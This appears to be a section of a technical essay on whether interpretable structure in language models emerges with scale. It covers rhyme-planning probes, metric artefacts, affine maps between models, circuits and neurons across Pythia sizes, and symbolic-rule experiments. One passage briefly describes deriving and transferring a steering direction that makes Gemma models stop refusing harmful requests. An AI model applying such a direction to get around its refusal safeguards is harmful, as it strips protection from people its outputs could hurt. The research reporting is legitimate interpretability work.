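*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) directly compares the information that can be read from a model's activations with the information the model uses, in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word the model would write, and tested them on 200 more. The probes used activations from either the line break or the first word of the second line. If the model gathers information about the rhyme at the line break, the probe there should do better than the one at the first word.

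The gap between the two probes grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest models. A study that relied only on this gap would have reported that planning emerges with scale in all three families.

Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at one token with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". They used five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each. The table gives the percentage of completions that rhymed with the new word when they replaced the activations at every layer.

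| Model | Parameters (billions) | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 59 | 2 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 87 | 0 |
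| Llama 3 | 8 | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 75 | 2 |

The high figures for the last word are weak evidence of planning. Replacing "fright" with "fear" changes the word that the model has to rhyme with, and a model that retrieved that word only when producing the rhyme would respond the same way. The line break is more informative, and only the largest Gemma model used the information there. In that model, the influence of the last word fell sharply around layer 30 while the influence of the line break rose, reaching 63% at layer 33 when the researchers replaced one layer at a time. Five attention heads that attend from the line break to the last word accounted for about 90% of that effect. The test used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied from 40% to 90% between them, but steering with a much larger set of prompts gave the same contrast between the three largest models.

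Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break in two models, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and the earlier Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Size alone cannot explain this result, because Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion did not use the line break. In the Gemma models the line break is a separate token, while Qwen and Llama merge it with the comma before it. That might help the Gemma models use the line break, but the smaller Gemma 3 models split the text in the same way and showed no effect. Differences in training probably matter as well.

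*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the search for rhyme planning with transcoders on open Gemma and Llama models. In one Gemma model, steering at the line break left the probability of the target word at about 5 × 10⁻⁸, while the same steering at the final token raised it to 0.457. Features that pointed to the rhyme were no more common at the line break than elsewhere, so the search found no plan there.

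Even models of similar size can differ in whether they respond to a direction that a probe finds. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories, then trained probes to predict the kinds of events that would come next. The probes beat the base rates for at least four events ahead, but clearly outperformed predictions from the text alone only for the next event. Most of the apparent foresight could therefore come from what the story had already established.

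Jung and colleagues then steered two of the models along the direction for events that change a relationship between characters. In OLMo 3.1, moderately strong steering raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24. In Gemma 4, whose probes had the highest scores of the four models, strong steering in either direction reduced the share and often produced broken text. They caution that steering at a different layer or with a different method might have worked in Gemma.

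## Checking whether smaller models already have the structure

When a large model has a clear representation and a smaller one scores poorly, researchers should check two things before concluding that the structure appeared somewhere in between. The scoring rule may have created the gap, and the smaller model may have a version of the structure that the first test missed.

### How a steady rise becomes a jump

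Suppose a direction separates true statements from false ones, and the scores of each group form a bell curve with the same spread. Let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A cutoff midway between the averages correctly sorts a share Φ(d/2) of the statements, where Φ is the bell-curve function from the transfer formula. The table lists four models from smallest to largest, with d rising by 1 from each model to the next.

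| d | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy above 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | No |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | No |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 | Yes |
| 4 | 98% | 1.00 | Yes |

The concept would seem to emerge in the third model if we required accuracy above 90%, but in the second if we required an AUROC above 0.9. The models are the same in both cases, and d rises by the same amount from each model to the next.

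To fix this, researchers should report d for every model, with its margin of error. With 200 true and 200 false statements, the standard error of d is about 0.11 when d is 1 and 0.15 when d is 3, so a study of this size would easily detect the steps in the table. As with any probe, researchers should calculate d on statements they did not use to fit the direction, and compare it with d for a copy of the model with random weights.

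A low transfer score can come from a weak signal or from a strong one that points in a different direction from the probe. For a probe from another context, the transfer formula gives an accuracy of about Φ(αd/2) if the noise is the same in every direction, where d is the separation in the new context and α is again the cosine between the two directions. If d is 4 in all four models and α rises from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the accuracies are again 69%, 84%, 93% and 98%. In this example the smallest model has a strong signal that is poorly aligned with the probe, whereas in the table it has a weak signal. Distinguishing the two cases requires separate figures for d and α.

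*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the corresponding argument that sudden gains on benchmarks come from the researcher's choice of metric. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, replies that tasks such as modular arithmetic still show discontinuities.

### Maps between a small model and a larger one

Another check is to look for a direction from one model in the activations of another. The two models usually have different widths, so researchers first need a map between their activations. Two studies published in June 2025 used an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant:

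h_large ≈ A h_small + p

To fit the affine map, researchers run the same text through both models and record each token's activations at one layer of each model. They then adjust A and p until the predicted activations are as close as possible to the real ones. The text is ordinary and has no concept labels, so the fitting does not favour any particular concept. An affine map can also stretch the activations, unlike the rotation used in the Pythia study that reported a jump at 410 million parameters. It is therefore a more forgiving test of whether a small model has the same information in a different arrangement.

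In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps on ten million tokens, mainly between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using layers at a similar relative depth. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions at once, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. They chose the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated best with those of the smaller one.

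To see what the maps preserve, Chen and colleagues ran a text through one model up to the chosen layer, mapped the activations into the other model, and let that model finish the computation. The table shows the resulting prediction error (lower is better).

| Pair of models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small | Large, mapped to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
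| Pythia, 70 and 160 million | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

In the GPT-2 pair, the later layers of the larger model continued from the smaller model's activations about as well as the smaller model did alone. Chen and colleagues take the results as evidence that models of different sizes share features, and note that the weaker model limits how well the combination performs. But in the Gemma pair, the error rose 0.92 above the larger model's own, while the two models alone differ by only 0.16. Either the small model's activations lack something that the larger one relies on at that layer, or they contain it in a form that an affine map cannot recover.

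The last column is weaker evidence of shared features, even though its results look more impressive. The error rises by at most 13% after the large model's activations are mapped into the smaller model's narrower space and back. But the penalty favors maps that do this accurately, so they can encode information in the small model's space that the small model itself never puts there.

### What carries over and what does not

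Chen and colleagues then mapped whole sparse autoencoders from small models to larger ones. The mapped autoencoders did better than random ones but clearly worse than autoencoders trained on the larger model, partly because a mapped autoencoder can detect and write only as many independent directions as the small model has dimensions. In the Pythia pair, training that began from the mapped autoencoder still reached a high reconstruction quality with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation for the map. Features also moved less from their starting directions than they did after a random start, so many were already close to their final directions.

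Probes trained on the activations of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model also worked on the larger Pythia model's activations, once these had been mapped into the smaller model's activation space. On eight classification datasets, they did nearly as well as probes trained directly on the larger model. Both models have fewer than 410 million parameters, so the result is not evidence for or against the reported jump.

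Steering was less consistent. The researchers calculated a direction for each of several European languages by subtracting average activations on English text from average activations on text in that language. Adding the direction should make a model answer in that language without being asked to. Directions mapped between the two Gemma models worked nearly as well as native ones for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few in between. Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for languages.

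To find out which kinds of feature transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about someone fostering cats, dogs and fish. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version, as a feature that marks the last comma in a list would be, and semantic otherwise. Then they measured how similarly each feature behaved before and after transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

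They suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the structural core stays similar. If so, size would mainly add narrow concepts, since structural features, such as one for the last comma of any list, are more abstract, in that they apply across topics, than features for meanings such as food. But the experiment followed features that the smaller model already had, so it can't show what the larger one adds. The sorting is also noisy because it depends on how well the rewritten sentences preserve structure.

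Bello and colleagues used refusals to test whether a direction mapped from one model to another changes behaviour. They subtracted the average activations for 128 harmful requests from those for 128 harmless instructions, which gives a direction that can make a model stop refusing. A direction mapped from either Gemma model to the other had about the same effect as the receiving model's own direction, though the test used only 15 responses at each steering strength. They also compared mapped and native directions on multiple-choice questions about a model's preferences, and their effects were highly correlated on most tasks.

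One of their supporting results is weaker than it looks. They fitted a linear map between sparse autoencoder dictionaries for the two models, each with 16,384 features, and report a total error of about 114, far below the error for random matrices. If every feature direction has length 1, as is usual, the dictionary being predicted has a total size of √16,384, or 128. The map then accounts for only about 21% of it, measured by squared error. A fit with 3,584 adjustable weights per column would account for about 22% of a table of random numbers, so the result may be no better than chance. The random matrices are a fair comparison only if they had the same total size as the dictionary. A close fit would have been surprising, because nothing makes feature 500 in one dictionary correspond to feature 500 in another trained separately.

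A probe and a steering direction also need different maps. Suppose a concept of strength s gives the activation s in a small model of width one and (s, 2s) in a larger model of width two, where the second number also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. The right direction for adding the concept to the larger model is (1, 2), but the right weights for reading it are close to (1, 0), because the first number is more reliable. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits the two maps separately, moves steering directions with the map into the new model and probes with the map out of it, and compares how well each kind transfers. The constant p should be left out when moving a steering direction, because a direction is a difference between two activations and p cancels out. Chen and colleagues left it out, while Bello and colleagues included it, which adds the same push to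 every direction they mapped.

The informative way to test a claim that a direction emerged with scale is to map the direction from the large model to the small one and compare its d with that of a probe trained on the small model itself. A high d would refute the claim that the small model lacks the direction, provided that a map from a random-weight copy of the small model did much worse. A low d would be harder to interpret, since the map may be poor. The existing studies cover only pairs that differ in size by less than a factor of five, and Bello and colleagues say it is unclear whether a 100-million-parameter model could steer one with 70 billion.

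### Circuits from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Two models could share a direction and still compute it differently. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared the computations in Pythia models at many points during training. It defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections between attention heads and blocks of neurons that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. Performance is measured while the rest of the network receives activations from a misleading prompt.

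Their best-understood task asks the model to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary". The circuit works in three steps:

- Some attention heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
- Other heads use this signal to steer later heads away from "John".
- The last heads copy the remaining name to the output, while others lower the score of the repeated one.

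The team measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected heads. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit differed slightly, lacking one type of head that detects repeated names. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

The timing was also similar across model sizes. Heads that continue a repeated pattern appeared after about 2 billion tokens in most models, less than 1% of the 300 billion in the full training run. Heads that copy names appeared after 2 to 8 billion. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks sooner. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the two-name task about as fast as the one with 160 million, while those in between were faster. Tigges and colleagues connect the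 similar timing with the idea that models learn skills in order of how often the skills are needed in the training text. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so they would need the common skills at the same time.

Individual components were less stable than the method they carried out. One head in the 160-million-parameter model started copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over. Larger models also used more components on average for the same task, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.9 for the four tasks. A researcher who looked for the same heads in each model, or counted them, would find a difference between sizes even where the method is the same.

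The study can't settle whether large models have new mechanisms, because the researchers chose simple tasks that small models can do, and such tasks will tend to show similarity. Tigges and colleagues say that harder tasks might show other trends. One harder task is choosing "a" or "an" to fit a planned noun, and there the middle-sized Qwen-3 models had only weak, nascent versions of the planning features. Later, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. It found that heads attending to the previous token appeared at roughly the same point in every run of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

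### Neurons that appear, split or stay

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues examined single neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect more than 100 properties of text, such as its language, a word's part of speech or a person's occupation. For each property, they varied the maximum number of neurons a probe could use, from 256 down to one. If a one-neuron probe does as well as a 256-neuron probe, the model has a neuron nearly dedicated to the property.

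On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property, but the pattern varied. Some properties, including facts about people, had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number at every size. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the last case by neurons splitting into more specialized ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. Suppose these three uses are equally common. The small model's neuron detects every capitalized word and has an F1 of 1. Each of the large model's neurons is active only for capitalized words but detects just a third of them, so its F1 is 0.5. A study that tracked only the best single neuron would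 report that the large model had lost the concept, although a probe using all three neurons would still detect capitalized words perfectly.

The appearance of a dedicated neuron can mislead in the opposite way, as with the sentiment neuron. If a probe using 256 neurons already detects a person's occupation in a small model, a dedicated occupation neuron in a larger model shows only that the information is arranged differently. Researchers therefore need probe scores for several values of k, the number of neurons the probe uses.

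Size also changes the effect of an intervention. Switching off one French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000. The larger model certainly handles French, and its other neurons probably supply much of the information that the switched-off neuron carried. Switching off one neuron in each model is therefore not a fair comparison. A fairer test would remove the same share of each model's information about French, for example by deleting every direction from which a probe can identify the language.

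Gurnee and colleagues warn that it is extremely hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one property, because it may also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample. Researchers have since largely moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, but a larger dictionary may split one broad feature into several narrow ones.

### How depth and data limit abstraction

Researchers have to control capacity, data and training length individually to separate their effects. Yang and colleagues' exact solution shows how depth, data and training length affect a simplified network without nonlinear steps.

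As with truth and its competing feature, let t be the part of the step from circle to square that is the same for red and blue figures, and f the part that reverses. The cosine α between the two steps again depends on how strong t is relative to f. For the last layer at the end of training, the theory gives

arctanh α = (1/(L + 1)) arctanh α_in + (L/(L + 1)) arctanh α_out,

where L is the number of hidden layers, α_in is the cosine in the inputs and α_out is the cosine in the targets. The function arctanh stretches the scale between −1 and 1 so that values near the ends lie far apart. The formula is a weighted average, and each added layer shifts weight from the inputs to the targets. If α_in is 0.2 and α_out is 0.6, the results are:

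| Hidden layers | Final cosine in the last layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 48 | 0.59 |

The cosine rises smoothly with depth, and nearly all the gain comes from the first dozen layers. It never exceeds 0.6, the limit set by the targets. If the targets were less abstract than the inputs, more depth would lower the cosine. The formula does not include the network's width, so in this setting wider layers don't change the final result.

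A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text, which varies even when the context is the same. Yang and colleagues expect such noisy targets to leave some of f in place, so even a very large model would not naturally reach a cosine of 1. Their experiments with small image networks agreed with the main predictions. Deeper networks ended with higher cosines, and later layers had higher cosines than earlier ones.

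Training length matters too, because the cosine overshoots its final value when t is stronger than f in the data. If the network starts with very small weights, the cosine gets close to 1 and can stay there for a long time. Two identical networks could then get very different scores if one stopped training during this period and the other after it.

The theory also implies that a nonlinear step usually lowers the cosine. Yang and colleagues tested this in a small Gemma 4 model with 18 concepts, each made up of word pairs in two languages. When they removed the nonlinear step just before the point where they read the activations, the alignment rose for all 18 concepts. Probe transfer improved or held steady for 17 of them, by about one percentage point on average. This small gain came without changing the model's size, so researchers comparing sizes should read activations from the same kind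 of position in each model.

### A small network that skips the shortcut

The clearest evidence against a simple link between size and abstraction is an experiment in which the smaller network learned the abstract rule earlier, relative to its accuracy. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks on short sequences of arbitrary tokens. Each prompt contains one example of a rule and the start of a second example. In "cat dog cat, sun moon", the rule is ABA, so the answer is "sun". In "cat dog dog, sun moon", the rule is ABB, so the answer is "moon".

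A network can get these right by representing the third token's role, A or B, whatever the token is, or by picking up statistical regularities about particular tokens. To tell which it did, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. They added the difference between the two averages to the activations for a new prompt and checked whether the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. The averages came from other tokens, so a switch means that the network uses a representation of the role that does not depend on the token.

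The table gives the share of answers that switched, measured when each network first reached 95% accuracy.

| Parameters (millions) | Different tokens | Rules | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 86 | 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 86 | 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 86 to 94 | 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |
| 0.53 | 50 | 2 | 96% |

With 50 tokens, the large network first solved the task without the abstract rule. There are about 11 million possible prompts with 50 tokens, and the 2 million different training prompts cover nearly a fifth of them, so a large network can answer many prompts correctly using statistics about particular tokens. When training continued, the large network developed the rule after about 6.5 times as many steps as it had needed to reach 95% accuracy. The small network, with two layers instead of twelve, developed the rule as it became accurate, though this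 took more steps than the large network needed to solve the task by the shortcut. Li and Webb conclude that the small network lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

The small network has the rule when it passes the accuracy threshold, but the large network has it only after much longer training. A researcher who tested both at the threshold would wrongly conclude that the rule disappears with scale. The result fits the compression explanation for languages in BLOOM, in which limited capacity pushes a model towards shared representations.

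More varied data removed the shortcut at the larger size. With 10,000 tokens and only 200 training prompts, almost no answers switched and the networks failed on new prompts, while with 100,000 prompts every answer switched. In another test, some tokens appeared only in role A and others only in role B. When every token had a fixed role, the networks were almost perfect on similar prompts, but the share of answers that switched fell from 98% to nearly zero. Networks trained this way on 100 tokens also failed when the roles were reversed, but networks trained on many more tokens did not. Architecture mattered much less. A 17-million-parameter network without attention switched its answer every time in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task.

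These networks are tiny and the task is artificial. The comparison of sizes covers only two networks, which differ in depth, width and number of attention heads, at a single vocabulary size. The networks also developed only part of the mechanism that earlier work had found in large language models, inferring the rule in a similar way but applying it differently. Still, the experiment shows that extra capacity can delay the abstract rule when the data is narrow, and that more varied data or longer training can restore it. Data and training length also mattered in the one-layer truth network, whose truth direction depended on false statements in the training data and appeared only after the network had memorized the facts.

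### Word classes before individual words

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, asked whether a model trained on ordinary text learns general patterns or individual cases first. They used 450 copies of the smallest GPT-2, saved across 400,000 training steps. One test compared verbs of giving, such as "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "walk". Both can be followed by "to the", but the next word is usually a recipient after a verb of giving and a place after a verb of motion.

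At each saved step, the researchers measured how much the model's predictions for the next word differed between every pair of verbs. The two classes separated about 50 steps before verbs within a class began to differ. If the model had learned verbs one at a time, each verb's predictions would have drifted apart from all the others before the classes formed. The division was clear by step 300, less than 0.1% of the way through training, and verbs in the same class kept diverging until the end of training. A second pair of classes, with verbs such as "speak" and "spray", separated at the same time as the individual verbs.

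To check whether the text itself produces this order, the researchers built a comparison from counts of the words found near each verb. As the counts grew, verbs first differed individually and only later grouped into classes. So a learner that stored examples would have shown the opposite order from GPT-2.

Grammatical patterns appeared in the same order in three training runs. Within the first 100 steps, the model distinguished verbs that need an object from verbs that don't, and it separated the verb classes soon after. It learned relative clauses, as in "the person that they sold the land to", at about step 950 for one class of verbs and step 1,900 for the other. Jian and Manning point out that the order might reflect how common each construction is.

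This evidence counts against the idea that a small model stores individual cases and only a larger one generalizes. But the classes are broad, and the researchers measured only the model's predictions, so the experiment does not show how the model represents a class. The result also fits the experiment with symbolic rules. English text has tens of thousands of distinct tokens in many constructions, and that kind of variety made the abstract rule appear in the 86-million-parameter network at the same time as the network became accurate. Jian and Manning tested only one model size, so the effect of parameter count is still unknown. A much larger model might separate the classes just as early, or it might have enough room to learn common verbs individually first.
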